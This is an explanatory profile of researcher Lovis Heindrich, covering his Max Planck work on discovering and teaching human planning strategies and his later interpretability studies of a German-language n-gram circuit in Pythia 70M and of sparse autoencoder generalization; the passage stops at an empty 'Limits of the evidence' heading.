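# Lovis Heindrich: from research on human planning to the interpretability of language models

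## Education, posts and background concepts

Lovis Heindrich is an artificial intelligence researcher whose earlier published work is about human planning and whose later work is about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs. At the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, Heindrich and colleagues used algorithms to find efficient ways of thinking a decision through, then built software tutors to teach people these strategies. Heindrich has since co-written two interpretability papers on language models. One traces how a small model processes German text, and the other tests whether a popular method for identifying a model's internal concepts still works on unfamiliar kinds of data.

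Five papers make up the core of Heindrich's work. They are worth reading partly because they trace the move from cognitive science to interpretability, and partly because both interpretability papers report findings that fit poorly with what earlier work had suggested.

### Career

Almost everything public about Heindrich's education comes from *Lovis Heindrich*, a short first-person staff profile from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Heindrich took a bachelor's degree in computer science in Darmstadt, working as a software developer on the side, and then an M.Sc. in Artificial Intelligence at Utrecht University in the Netherlands, focusing on machine learning, intelligent agents and cognitive processing. The profile doesn't name the university in Darmstadt. Its only date for the master's degree is "this summer", and the page is undated, so the years of both degrees are unknown.

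When Heindrich wrote the profile, Heindrich was working on two projects in the institute's Rationality Enhancement group, Strategy Discovery and Cognitive Tutors. The earliest dated evidence of this post is a planning paper of 31 January 2021, *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021), which lists the Tübingen institute as the address of every author. Heindrich was therefore at the institute by January 2021. Falk Lieder was the paper's last and corresponding author, and he is also the senior author of Heindrich's two later planning papers. The Utrecht degree may date from the summer of 2020, but the paper does not establish this, because master's students often join a research group before they graduate.

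The end of the post is just as hard to date. The group now lists the profile under its alumni, and a copy on the website of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (*Lovis Heindrich*), has an added, undated note that Heindrich has left the institute. The affiliations on the papers are a poor guide. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (Heindrich, Consul and Lieder, 2024) and *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects* (Heindrich and Lieder, 2024) are both dated 7 June 2024 and still place Heindrich at Max Planck. But Heindrich had already signed a different paper as "Independent" in November 2023, and the tutor paper had first gone online in February 2023. The affiliation probably records where Heindrich did the work, as is common when a paper comes out after its author has moved on.

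The paper by Lucia Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues came out of MATS and marks Heindrich's change of field. Heindrich spent the summer of 2023 on the programme, then called SERI MATS, which pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. The paper's page on the MATS website lists Quirke and Heindrich as the project's MATS fellows. According to the same page, each cohort now works for 12 weeks in Berkeley, California, and some scholars go on to an optional extension of 6 to 12 months in London. The terms in 2023 may have differed, and it is unclear whether Heindrich took an extension.

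Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) describe the division of labour on the project in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. (An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, the units in which a language model reads text.) Quirke and Heindrich led the work together, ran all the experiments and wrote the paper, and they randomized the order of their names. Neel Nanda was the main supervisor and Wes Gurnee, at MIT, the co-supervisor. Nanda, an interpretability researcher, signed the paper as independent; by January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed him at Google DeepMind. He and Joseph Bloom wrote TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting language models, and Heindrich and his co-authors thank its developers in both interpretability papers.

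No source gives a reason for Heindrich's move from planning research to interpretability, or documents a post for him between the end of 2023 and the summer of 2024.

Heindrich then made a research visit to Philip Torr's group at the University of Oxford, the Torr Vision Group. The visit led to a paper with Torr and others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model's internal features for "answerability", meaning whether it can answer a given question, carry over from one kind of question to another. The paper lists no home institution for Heindrich, only a footnote about the visit. The other co-authors were Fazl Barez, of Oxford and an organisation called WhiteBox, and Veronika Thost, of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. Heindrich thanked all three co-authors for supervision, and thanked Nanda among those who had helped to arrange and fund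 the project.

In *Understanding SAE features using Sparse Feature Circuits*, a final report to Manifund, the platform that channelled a grant to the project, Heindrich listed three months of full-time work from June through August and another five months part time, with the Torr Vision Group covering travel and computing. Heindrich did not give the year, so the dates of the visit have to be inferred. The work almost certainly began in June 2024, because the eight months would then end in January 2025, and the paper appeared that February. There is no record of how much of the part-time work Heindrich did in Oxford. A workshop at ICML 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper, which appears to be Heindrich's latest.

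The only later event found is a 90-minute session in Dortmund on 23 March 2026, which Heindrich and Katharina Beckh convened and where both spoke. The programme lists it as the Lamarr Institute's *Exchange on Interpretability* (2026). According to the Lamarr Institute's *Katharina Beckh* page, the institute is a German institute for machine learning and AI with several sites, and Beckh is a research associate at its Fraunhofer IAIS site who works on explainable language models.

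Circumstances suggest that Heindrich works at the Lamarr Institute, but no staff page has been found that confirms a current post there or anywhere else. The session was part of the institute's *Lamarr Lab Visits* (2026), a series that appears to be internal and is meant to bring people together across the institute's locations and research areas. Participants were left to propose and chair the sessions (Lamarr Institute, *Program*, 2026), and the feedback form includes a question about which Lamarr location the respondent works at (Lamarr Institute, 2026). But a guest or collaborator could also chair a session under these rules, and the programme lists no affiliation for Heindrich.

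### Concepts behind the interpretability work

The MATS and Oxford projects share a few terms, which one example can introduce. A language model is processing the German sentence "Die Sitzung ist geschlossen" ("The sitting is closed"), a line typical of the European Parliament records from which Quirke and Heindrich drew their test text.

The model does not work on words as such. It first cuts the text into **tokens**, which are whole words or pieces of words, so that "geschlossen" might become "gesch" and "lossen". After each token the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The **prediction loss** measures how badly this went. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model has just read "gesch" and gives "lossen" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at a probability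 of 0.05 it would be 3.0, and at certainty it would be zero. Researchers average this over thousands of tokens to get one figure for how well a model predicts, say, German text. (These probabilities, and those below, are invented for illustration.)

Between the token going in and the probabilities coming out, the model keeps a running vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This is the **residual stream**. Every layer of the network computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it:

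new stream = old stream + layer(old stream)

Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "gesch" can come to reflect the "Die" at the start of the sentence. Feed-forward layers work on each token's vector separately. Since layers only add, what an early layer writes into the stream stays there for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it out. The vector after the last layer determines the probabilities.

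In both projects, a **neuron** is one unit in a feed-forward layer. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's residual stream and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation on that token. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by the activation, to the stream. For example, a neuron might have a high activation on every token of "Die Sitzung ist geschlossen" and an activation near zero on "The sitting is closed". If it did this for German and English text in general, it would add a large multiple of its vector to the stream whenever the text is German, and later layers could respond to it.

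The property that the neuron tracks, "this text is German", is a **feature**, which is something about the input that the network represents internally. Features seldom match neurons one to one. Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated features, as Quirke and colleagues point out. Researchers call a neuron that responds to only one feature monosemantic. At Oxford, Heindrich tested sparse autoencoders, which were developed to address this mismatch. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few entries in a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one feature, even where no single neuron does.

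Researchers usually use a **linear probe** to test whether a neuron or a dictionary entry tracks German. They run the model on many texts labelled "German" or "English", record the activations, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from them. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and applies a cut-off. If the probe does well on texts that were not used in training, the activations contained information about the language. The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one might compute the language from information that the model had never organised by language.

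A probe can take the whole residual stream as input, or just one number. A probe on one number is little more than a threshold, for example one that labels text as German when the activation is above a certain value. Gurnee, Nanda and others had used such probes to look for meaningful neurons, and both of Heindrich's interpretability projects used them too. Quirke and Heindrich applied them to single neurons at MATS, while at Oxford Heindrich and colleagues applied them to single sparse autoencoder features and compared the results with those of probes on the full residual stream. The full-stream probe has many more adjustable weights, which gives it an advantage on data like its training data but doesn't guarantee that it will do well on other data.

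Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. A neuron could separate German from English flawlessly while no later layer used its output. To test whether a component matters, researchers use **ablation**, which means disabling the component and measuring how the predictions change. The crude version sets the neuron's activation to zero, but this can do damage of its own, because later layers may depend on the neuron's ordinary background level and may never normally receive a zero. Mean ablation instead replaces the activation with an average, which removes the information that varies from text to text and keeps the constant part. In the MATS project the average came from English text, so the ablated neuron behaved on every German token as it typically would on English.

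In the example, suppose the researcher fixes the German neuron in this way, runs the sentence again, and sees the probability of "lossen" after "gesch" drop from 0.5 to 0.25. The loss rises from 0.69 to 1.39, and this increase measures how much the prediction depended on the neuron. If the loss had not changed, that would suggest the model was not using the neuron for this prediction, but it would not prove it, because other components can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

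An important neuron may affect the model's output through other neurons. For example, a neuron in a later layer might respond to the fragment "gesch" and raise the probability of "lossen", but only if the German neuron has already changed the residual stream. The two neurons then form a **circuit**, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable task, in this case completing a German word. Ablating only the German neuron would raise the loss without showing why. To find the circuit, the researcher also has to hold the later components fixed and measure how much of the increase in loss disappears.

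## Finding and teaching planning strategies at the Max Planck Institute

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. Someone with three options at each of eight steps faces 6,561 sequences, too many to compare one by one. The Rationality Enhancement group therefore looked for ways of planning that lead to good decisions with little thought. Its researchers used algorithms to find such strategies, which they call automatic strategy discovery, and built software called cognitive tutors to teach them. In the staff profile at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Heindrich described the goal as teaching people optimal strategies for complex real-world tasks such as time management.

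### What a computation is worth

To search for good strategies, the group needed a way to score them. It took one from resource rationality, a framework in cognitive science that judges a strategy by how well it uses limited time and attention. Consul and colleagues define the score as

score = expected reward of the resulting decision − λ × expected number of planning steps

where λ is the cost of one planning step. A planning step, or computation, is anything that improves the decision-maker's information before acting, such as looking up a price. Finding the strategy with the highest score is a problem of **metareasoning**, which means deciding which computations are worth their cost before acting.

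The key quantity is the **value of a computation**, which in its simplest form is the expected value of the best choice after the computation, minus the value of the best choice before it, minus the cost of the computation. Suppose option A is worth 5, option B is worth 8 or 0 with equal chance, and checking B costs 0.5. Without checking, a person would take A, because B is worth only 4 on average. After checking, the person would take B if it is worth 8 and A otherwise, so the best choice would be worth 6.5 on average. The check therefore has a value of 6.5 − 5 − 0.5 = 1. If A were worth 9, the check would have a value of −0.5, because no result could change the choice.

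This suggests a simple rule of always performing the computation with the highest value and stopping when none has a positive value. But the rule is short-sighted, or myopic, because it values each computation as if it were the last. Suppose A is still worth 5, but B has two hidden parts, each equally likely to be worth 3 or 0, and each check costs 0.05. A single check can't change the choice, because B is worth only 4.5 on average even if the check finds a 3, so the myopic rule stops at once. But a person who checks one part, and checks the other only after finding a 3, gains 0.175 on average after subtracting the cost of the checks. The full definition of a computation's value, from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, avoids this problem by assuming that the person continues optimally after the computation. The group could calculate this value exactly for a small three-step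 task, but larger problems usually require too much computation, so the algorithms in Heindrich's papers approximate it.

The group models planning as a metalevel Markov decision process. The state is what the person currently believes. The actions are computations, plus one action that ends planning and carries out the best plan found so far. A strategy is a rule that picks an action for every belief state.

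Thinking is hard to observe, so the researchers used clicks to track it. Participants see a map on which every location has a hidden reward or loss. They can pay a small fee to click on a location and reveal its value, and they can stop at any point and choose a route. Each click counts as one planning step. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies* that this is a simplification, because people may also plan in their heads and the fee is only a stand-in for mental effort.

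Heindrich did not co-write that paper, but it describes the tutor that the later ones build on. After a poor click, the tutor showed the learner which click would have been better and imposed a short wait. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is optimal, people who trained with it scored 94.4 on a three-step task, compared with 77.0 for people who practised without feedback. In a separate experiment, the wait and the message together produced a significant gain, but neither did alone.

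The wait makes sense if people learn how to plan partly from reward and punishment, which is one of the ideas behind the group's metacognitive learning project. The *Metacognitive Learning* page of the Rational Altruism Lab, Lieder's lab at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), lists Heindrich as a member of the project. The project's researchers study how people learn when to use which strategy, and how they discover and refine their own strategies. They measure how people's planning changes with practice and build models to predict those changes. For example, in *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?*, which Heindrich did not co-author, He and Lieder (2023) fitted 86 models of such learning to human data. The researchers also use what they learn about people to design algorithms, including Bayesian Metalevel Policy Search (BMPS), which Heindrich's earliest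 planning paper extended.

### Choosing a goal before a route

Heindrich is the second of four authors on that paper, after Saksham Consul and before Jugoslav Stojcheski and Lieder. Lieder's CV at UCLA marks Consul's and Heindrich's names with the same symbol, probably to indicate equal contributions, and lists the journal as *Computational Brain & Behavior* (2022).

BMPS calculates the value of a computation by mixing the myopic value with more optimistic estimates, which assume that the person will learn everything relevant. It then tunes the mixture to get the best average score. This helps with cases like the two-part option above, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of locations. In eight hours, BMPS could find strategies for maps of at most 36 locations.

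Consul and colleagues got around this by copying something people do. A traveller normally settles on a destination before working out how to reach a particular airport terminal. Their algorithm divides planning in the same way:

1. Look only at the possible final destinations, and keep checking their values until another check is no longer worth its cost. Take the best one as the goal.
2. Look only at locations on the way to that goal, again checking only where it pays, and find a route.
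3. If the route turns out so badly that another goal now looks better, switch to that goal.

On a map with five goals and 17 locations on the way to each, this cuts the options at any moment from about 85 computations to at most 22. A second change merges locations during the calculation, which saves more time without changing the answer. Together, the two changes reduced the average time per problem on this map from 203 seconds to 0.27, with no significant loss of performance. The largest map that BMPS could handle in eight hours grew from 36 locations to 540.

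The strategy is easy to follow. The planner looks at destinations until a sufficiently good one turns up, then works backwards from it, dropping any route as soon as a large loss appears on it. The original BMPS produced the same kind of strategy on these maps, so the strategy isn't just a result of how the new algorithm divides the problem.

This division can lower the score, because the algorithm picks a goal without considering the value of the route there. The loss is small when goal values vary much more than route values. When the spread of the goal values was only about a third of the spread of the route values, the strategy scored about 10% lower than BMPS. Switching goals helps, but the algorithm switches only when the current goal's expected value falls below the average for the others, so it can stay with a fairly good goal and miss a better one.

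The paper describes the result as superhuman computational efficiency. On a map with rare but very large losses, the algorithm's strategy averaged 41 points, while people averaged −80. But the human average comes from 26 online workers who had five practice rounds each. The researchers had excluded the other 22 of the original 48 for not clicking at all in most test rounds. The comparison is good evidence that beginners find the task hard, but provides little evidence about experienced planners.

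The researchers then tested whether people could learn the strategies. In their first experiment, 168 participants, divided equally among four groups, planned flights across a network with ten possible final destinations. One group watched ten demonstrations of the new strategy: three of choosing a goal, three of choosing a route and four of the whole procedure. Another watched demonstrations of the strategy that BMPS had found for a two-destination version. A third practised a three-step task with the older feedback tutor, and the fourth only practised the full task. In the test, people who had seen the new strategy earned 204 points per round, compared with 177 for practice alone and 167 for the feedback tutor. The advantage over practice alone was fairly small, at 0.30 standard deviations. Neither of the other tutors did significantly better than practice alone.

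Only the new tutor could demonstrate the task everyone was tested on, because the older algorithms were too slow for it. Its advantage could have come partly from training people on the map used in the test, so it is hard to tell how much the strategy itself mattered.

The second experiment largely deals with this problem. Every route passed through a location with a 10% chance of a 1,500-point loss, so taking a route blind carried an expected loss of 150 points, while checking the dangerous location used up only 10. The researchers recruited 201 people and analysed data from 169. One group watched demonstrations in which the planner checked for the loss and switched goals if it appeared, and averaged −27 points. Another group watched demonstrations on the same large map without any switching and averaged −94, no better than people who had practised alone (−103) or with feedback on a smaller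 map (−108). Demonstrations on the large map were therefore not enough by themselves.

Even so, the best group lost points on average, while the algorithm would have made a profit. The paper concludes that participants had not fully understood the strategy, and that demonstrations alone are a limited way to teach anything this complicated.

### Planning with unreliable information

In these tasks a click always reveals the truth. Real information is often less reliable, which affects both what is worth checking and how often. If the check in the earlier choice between a sure 5 and a gamble on 8 or 0 is right only 80% of the time, option B is worth 6.4 on average after a good result. The best choice after checking is then worth 5.7 on average, and the net value of the check falls from 1.0 to 0.2. Checking again after a good result, which was pointless when checks were perfect, would now add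 0.32. That is less than the 0.5 fee, so a second check would be worthwhile only if the fee were below 0.32.

Heindrich took this up as first author of the tutor paper, written with Consul and Lieder and originally titled *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023). In a partially observable environment, the planner gets only noisy evidence about the true values. Heindrich, Consul and Lieder present their algorithm, MGPO, as the first to discover resource-rational strategies for people planning under these conditions.

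MGPO uses the myopic rule again. It estimates how much each possible check would improve the decision if the person had to choose immediately afterwards, and selects the check with the largest expected gain. As the two-part example showed, this can miss checks that are useful only in combination. Heindrich and Lieder later explained that MGPO uses this rule because looking further ahead takes a great deal of computation when every observation is uncertain.

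Learners now repeatedly chose between possible checks and got feedback on their choices, instead of watching demonstrations. The problems gradually became harder, an approach psychologists call shaping. Heindrich and Lieder report that training with this tutor significantly improved people's planning.

### Choosing between projects

The earlier tasks were games with artificial maps. Heindrich and Lieder, with Heindrich again as first author, then applied the method to a real decision that organisations face, choosing one of several projects when expert advice is costly. They argued that companies seldom use formal selection methods because they are too laborious, and that few chief executives would let a machine decide. A simple strategy that people can carry out themselves might therefore be more useful.

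Heindrich and Lieder based the task on a case from an Iranian financial institution, where six experts had rated five projects from one to five on six criteria, some of which carried more weight than others. The institution had all 180 ratings for free. In the task, the decision-maker has to pay for each rating, can ask for at most five, and has to take into account that some experts are more reliable than others.

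Their algorithm, MGPS, adapts MGPO to these conditions. For each question, it calculates how likely each of the five possible ratings is and how that rating would change the estimate of the project. A question is useful only if its answer could change which project is in the lead, either because a low rating could drop the leader behind the runner-up or because a high rating could put another project in front. The algorithm weighs the expected improvement against the expert's fee, selects the best question, and stops when no question is worth asking.

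On 5,000 simulated problems, MGPS did slightly better than PO-UCT, a general method that simulates many possible sequences of questions. MGPS took 0.9 seconds per problem, while the most thorough version of PO-UCT took 10.9 seconds. Speed matters for a tutor because it has to give feedback while the learner is waiting.

The strategy it found is to start by asking expert 2 to rate a project on organisational readiness, the criterion with the most weight. If the rating is below five, the decision-maker asks the same expert about another project. If it is five, they ask expert 6 for a second opinion and choose the project if that rating is also five. Otherwise they move on to another project, until they have used all five questions.

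To teach this, the tutor started with two projects and one available question, and built up over ten rounds to five projects and nine available questions. When participants chose poorly, the tutor corrected them and made them wait briefly. The 301 participants, recruited online, trained with this tutor, with a dummy tutor that gave random feedback, or without a tutor. All then completed ten test rounds.

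The researchers scaled the scores so that asking questions at random scored zero and one unit equalled one standard deviation of the participants' scores. People who had used the tutor averaged 0.33. The dummy-tutor and no-tutor groups averaged 0.02 and −0.02, so people without real feedback did about as well as random questioning. The algorithm's own strategy scored 1.17, which means training closed a bit less than a third of the gap between untrained people and the algorithm.

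| What participants did in the test | With the tutor | Without a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Began with a question the algorithm would ask | 56% | 33% |
| Asked one of the two most reliable experts | 73% | 43% |
| Asked about the most important criterion | 64% | 43% |
| Moved to another project after a rating below five | 65% | 65% |
| Asked again about the same project after a five | 11% | 7% |

The last two rows leave out rounds that began with a poor question. People learned whom to ask and what to ask about, but they hardly ever learned to get a second opinion on a promising project, even though this is half of what makes the strategy effective. Both groups moved on equally often after a disappointing rating, so people didn't need to be taught this.

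The experiment can't show whether ten rounds with a tutor are better than being told the rule, because neither control group received the strategy in writing. That comparison would have been useful, since the strategy is short enough to print on a card. Heindrich and Lieder suggest that future work could generate readable recommendations automatically.

The model may also not match the institution's real problem well. Heindrich and Lieder estimated each expert's reliability from how closely the expert's ratings agreed with those of the other five. An expert who was right when everyone else was wrong would therefore count as unreliable, and the strategy would tend to avoid that person. Heindrich and Lieder based the consultation fee on rough guesses of $5,000 per consultation and $10 million at stake. They acknowledge that they don't know how accurate such estimates have to be, and that the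 myopic calculation could fail if the criteria depended on one another. They have since retitled the paper *Discovering the curriculum with AI*, and its subtitle calls it a proof-of-concept demonstration, which seems about right.

### From the laboratory to real decisions

In both the flight-planning and project-selection experiments, the people who learned the new strategy took their test immediately afterwards, on the kind of problem they had just practised. The results show that people can learn part of a strategy in under an hour, but not whether they would still use it a month later or recognise that it applies to a decision at work.

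The best evidence on this comes from Callaway and colleagues, who tested their original tutor on tasks that differed from the training. When people moved from the three-step task to a harder, five-step version with a different cover story, those who had used the tutor scored 74.6 out of 100, against 57.5 for those who had practised without feedback. In another experiment, the researchers waited 24 hours before the test, and the tutored group still scored higher, at 81.2 against 57.6.

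The tutor's benefit shrank considerably when the new task looked different. Participants had to plan a cheap road trip by looking up hotel prices, and the trip had to end in a city with an airport. Prices varied most in those cities, so it made sense to check them first, as the tutor had taught people to do with final destinations. Almost everyone who used the tutor did this by the end of training, but they began this way in only 46% of rounds of the road trip task. They scored 52 on average, against 44 for people who had practised without feedback, an effect of 0.18 standard deviations. Their lead over people who had received ordinary feedback on their moves was not statistically significant.

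Callaway and colleagues say even this is probably an upper bound on what to expect in real life. Both tasks were part of the same online experiment, and participants had answered questions encouraging them to think about where else the strategy might apply, hints that someone planning a holiday or a budget would not get.

One response is to train people on the decision they will face, so that they have less to transfer from one task to another. Callaway and colleagues recommend this, and the project-selection tutor is a step in that direction. But its users were online participants choosing between simulated projects, and Heindrich and Lieder leave testing it on real decisions to future work. Lieder is the last author of all four tutor papers, so the evidence comes from one group of collaborators.

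Even after training on realistic tasks, people would still have to judge when a strategy applies. In a further experiment by Callaway and colleagues, participants kept using their learned strategy in a setting where it had no particular advantage. This did them little harm, but it might be harmful in other settings, and the team thinks researchers should solve this problem before anyone uses such tutors in the real world.

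## The circuit for German text studied at MATS

Heindrich's first interpretability project, in the summer of 2023, built on a result from a few months earlier. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) had searched seven language models for neurons that respond to one recognisable property of a text. They found some, which they called context neurons, that were active on almost every token of French, Go code or US patent documents, and on little else. In the smallest model, switching off the French neuron alone raised the prediction loss on French text by an average of 8%.

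That is a large effect for one neuron among about 12,000, and it raised the question of what the rest of the network did with the information. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that context neurons help the model tell identical tokens apart. The word "return", for example, occurs in many programming languages, and one neuron responded to it only in Go code.

Quirke and colleagues looked for the answer in the German counterpart of the French neuron, in the same small model, Pythia 70M. Pythia is a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, which released checkpoints (copies saved throughout training) along with the finished models. The team could therefore study when each part of a mechanism appeared as well as how the finished mechanism worked.

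### How the circuit works

The paper focuses on L3N669, neuron 669 in layer 3. When it fires, the vector it adds to the residual stream directly raises the probability of common German tokens. The vector also enables neurons in later layers that detect the beginning of a common German n-gram and raise the probability of the token that usually completes it. If L3N669 has not fired, these later neurons stay largely inactive. Quirke and colleagues call the combination a contextual n-gram.

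Quirke and colleagues note that contextual n-grams do not correspond to individual neurons, so several later neurons probably jointly recognise each n-gram.

### How the team measured it

To find German neurons, the team collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English text for every neuron in the model. They trained a one-neuron probe on 16,000 of these and tested it on the other 4,000. They scored each probe by its F1, which combines precision (the share of tokens labelled German that really are German) with recall (the share of German tokens that the probe catches):

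F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A probe that labelled everything German would have an F1 of about 0.67 on such a balanced test, so a score has to be well above that to mean much. An F1 of 0.97 is very good. With equal precision and recall, a probe with that score would miss about 60 of 2,000 German tokens and mislabel about 60 English ones.

To test whether a neuron mattered, the team used mean ablation, replacing the neuron's activation with its average on English text. Gurnee and colleagues had set their neurons to zero instead, so their 8% for French is not strictly comparable with the German figures.

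Ablating the neuron measures only its **total effect**. The **direct effect** is how the neuron changes the output directly through the residual stream, and the **indirect effect** is how it changes the output by altering the computations of later layers. To isolate the direct effect, the team ran the intact model and stored the outputs of all later layers. They then ran the model again with the neuron ablated and put the stored outputs back in, which kept the later layers' outputs unchanged. To isolate the indirect effect, they took the later layers' outputs from a run with the neuron ablated and inserted them into a run with the neuron intact.

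A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that in the sentence "Die Sitzung ist geschlossen", the intact model gives "lossen" a probability p of 0.5. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are easiest to work with because separate contributions to them can be added. The German neuron contributes 0.3 directly, and a later neuron contributes 0.8, but only if the German neuron has fired.

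| Contribution removed | Log-odds | Probability of "lossen" | Loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | – |
| Direct | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Indirect | −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.48 |
| Both | −1.1 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

Most of the increase in loss in this example comes through the later neuron. The two separate increases add up to 0.64 rather than 0.69, because loss does not change in proportion to the log-odds. The method therefore shows which route matters more, but doesn't divide the total exactly between them. It also can't show which later components are responsible, since the indirect effect includes attention layers as well as feed-forward neurons.

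The team also examined the direct effect with **direct logit attribution**, which requires only the model's weights. An unembedding matrix converts the final residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by this matrix gives one number per token, which measures how strongly the neuron raises or lowers that token's logit when it fires. Quirke and colleagues averaged these numbers over 188 frequent German tokens and 188 frequent English ones, leaving out tokens frequent in both languages. L3N669 strongly boosted the German tokens, while its average effect on the English ones stayed near zero throughout training.

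To study the indirect effect, the team looked for trigrams that the intact model predicted well and the ablated model predicted badly, and where the ablation did more damage through later layers than directly. They placed each trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German ones, to check that the model was responding to the trigram and not to the surrounding sentence. This left them with 189 trigrams.

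### When each part appeared

The paper measures training time in checkpoints. EleutherAI saved Pythia at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. The table converts checkpoints to steps on the assumption that Quirke and colleagues numbered them in this order, starting from zero.

| Checkpoint | Likely training step | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | The model learns almost all the trigrams, and many neurons detect German |
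| 13 | 3,000 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.9 |
| 20 | 10,000 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.97 |
| 100 | 90,000 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by over 10% |

Around checkpoint 10, the model acquired both parts of the circuit together, as its overall loss on German and English text fell steeply. But the parts were not yet connected, and until about checkpoint 30, ablating L3N669 barely changed the loss on the trigrams. The effect grew gradually over the rest of training, until ablation more than doubled that loss. The intact model's predictions of the trigrams hardly improved during this time, so it had come to rely on the neuron for predictions it could already make without it.

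The early checkpoints are much closer together than the later ones, which could make a change look more or less sudden than it was. But if the conversion to training steps is right, the contrast remains, because the first change took a few thousand steps at most, while the effect of ablation on German text grew over about 80,000.

Many neurons besides L3N669 detected German text. At some point in training, 229 neurons, nearly 2% of the model's feed-forward neurons, reached an F1 of at least 0.85. Most of them lost this ability between checkpoints 10 and 15. Ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss, although many would have looked important from their probe scores alone. Quirke and colleagues couldn't explain why the model learned so many detectors that it barely used.

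### A circuit made of circuits

Quirke and colleagues call the contextual n-gram circuit a **second-order circuit**, meaning a circuit that forms gradually from existing parts. Before the two parts were connected, German detection helped the model predict common German tokens, and the n-gram neurons helped it complete familiar sequences.

Researchers had more often seen circuits appear suddenly. The standard example is the induction head, part of a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. One attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, records which token came before each position. A head in a later layer uses this record to find the earlier occurrence and copy the token that followed it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) attributes the sudden appearance of this mechanism to three interacting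 subcircuits. This makes sense if the parts are of little use alone, because the loss then can't fall much until all of them work.

A newer theory, in *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), predicts that a circuit forms suddenly when all of its parts have to be in place at once, and in stages when the parts are useful individually. The early stages of the German circuit fit the second case well. But the theory still treats the final step as all-or-nothing, and in the German circuit that step was slower than the earlier ones.

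### The challenge to the quantization model

The gradual formation of the circuit also bears on a theory from earlier in 2023. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, wanted to explain why a language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model gets larger or trains for longer, while some of its abilities seem to appear all at once. They proposed that knowledge comes in discrete units called quanta, which a model has either learned or not learned. A model learns the most useful quanta first. The kth quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant, so a model that has learned the first n quanta has an average loss of about

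L(n) ≈ a + C × n^−α

where a is the loss that would remain if the model had learned every quantum, and C is a constant. Each quantum arrives suddenly, but there are so many, and most matter so little, that the total falls smoothly. Small neural networks behaved roughly like this on an artificial task made up of 500 subtasks. They learned individual subtasks abruptly while the overall loss followed a smooth curve.

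When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on real language, they found that predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes rather than just one. They call such tokens polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes, and suggest that each one benefits from several quanta.

This makes the theory hard to refute with a gradual curve. The growing dependence on L3N669 could be the sum of many small jumps, perhaps one for each n-gram. Quirke and colleagues report that specific n-grams also came to depend on the neuron gradually, but their published curves are averages and medians over the whole set. Even a single trigram could change in several small jumps.

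The lack of a drop in loss is harder to fit into the theory. Quanta are things a model must learn in order to reduce its loss, and it learns the most helpful ones first. A circuit that reorganises existing abilities without improving predictions has no obvious place in that order. Quirke and colleagues concluded that their findings complicate the quantization model, but explicitly did not claim to refute it.

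Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) later extended their model and suggested that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. That would make slow learning less surprising, but it would not explain why a model learns something with no visible benefit.

### Why the circuit might form

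Quirke and colleagues suspect that the explanation involves **superposition**, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for many features. N-grams are good candidates because there are far too many to give each its own neuron. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion trigrams. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to the phrase "social security", but also to many unrelated phrases. By adding the activations of three such neurons, they could separate "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they had observed.

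The drawback is that unrelated text can partly activate the neurons for an n-gram, and this interference adds noise to the predictions. If the neurons for German n-grams could fire only in German text, they would activate by mistake less often in English or computer code. On this view, the circuit helps the model make better use of its limited space.

This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it. They show that the trigrams came to depend on L3N669, but not that this dependence reduced interference. The trigram loss would also be a poor measure of the benefit, because the team measured it on German text and the false alarms would occur in non-German text. A more direct test would be to run non-German text through the model at successive checkpoints and see whether the n-gram neurons respond less as the circuit forms.

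### Limits of the evidence

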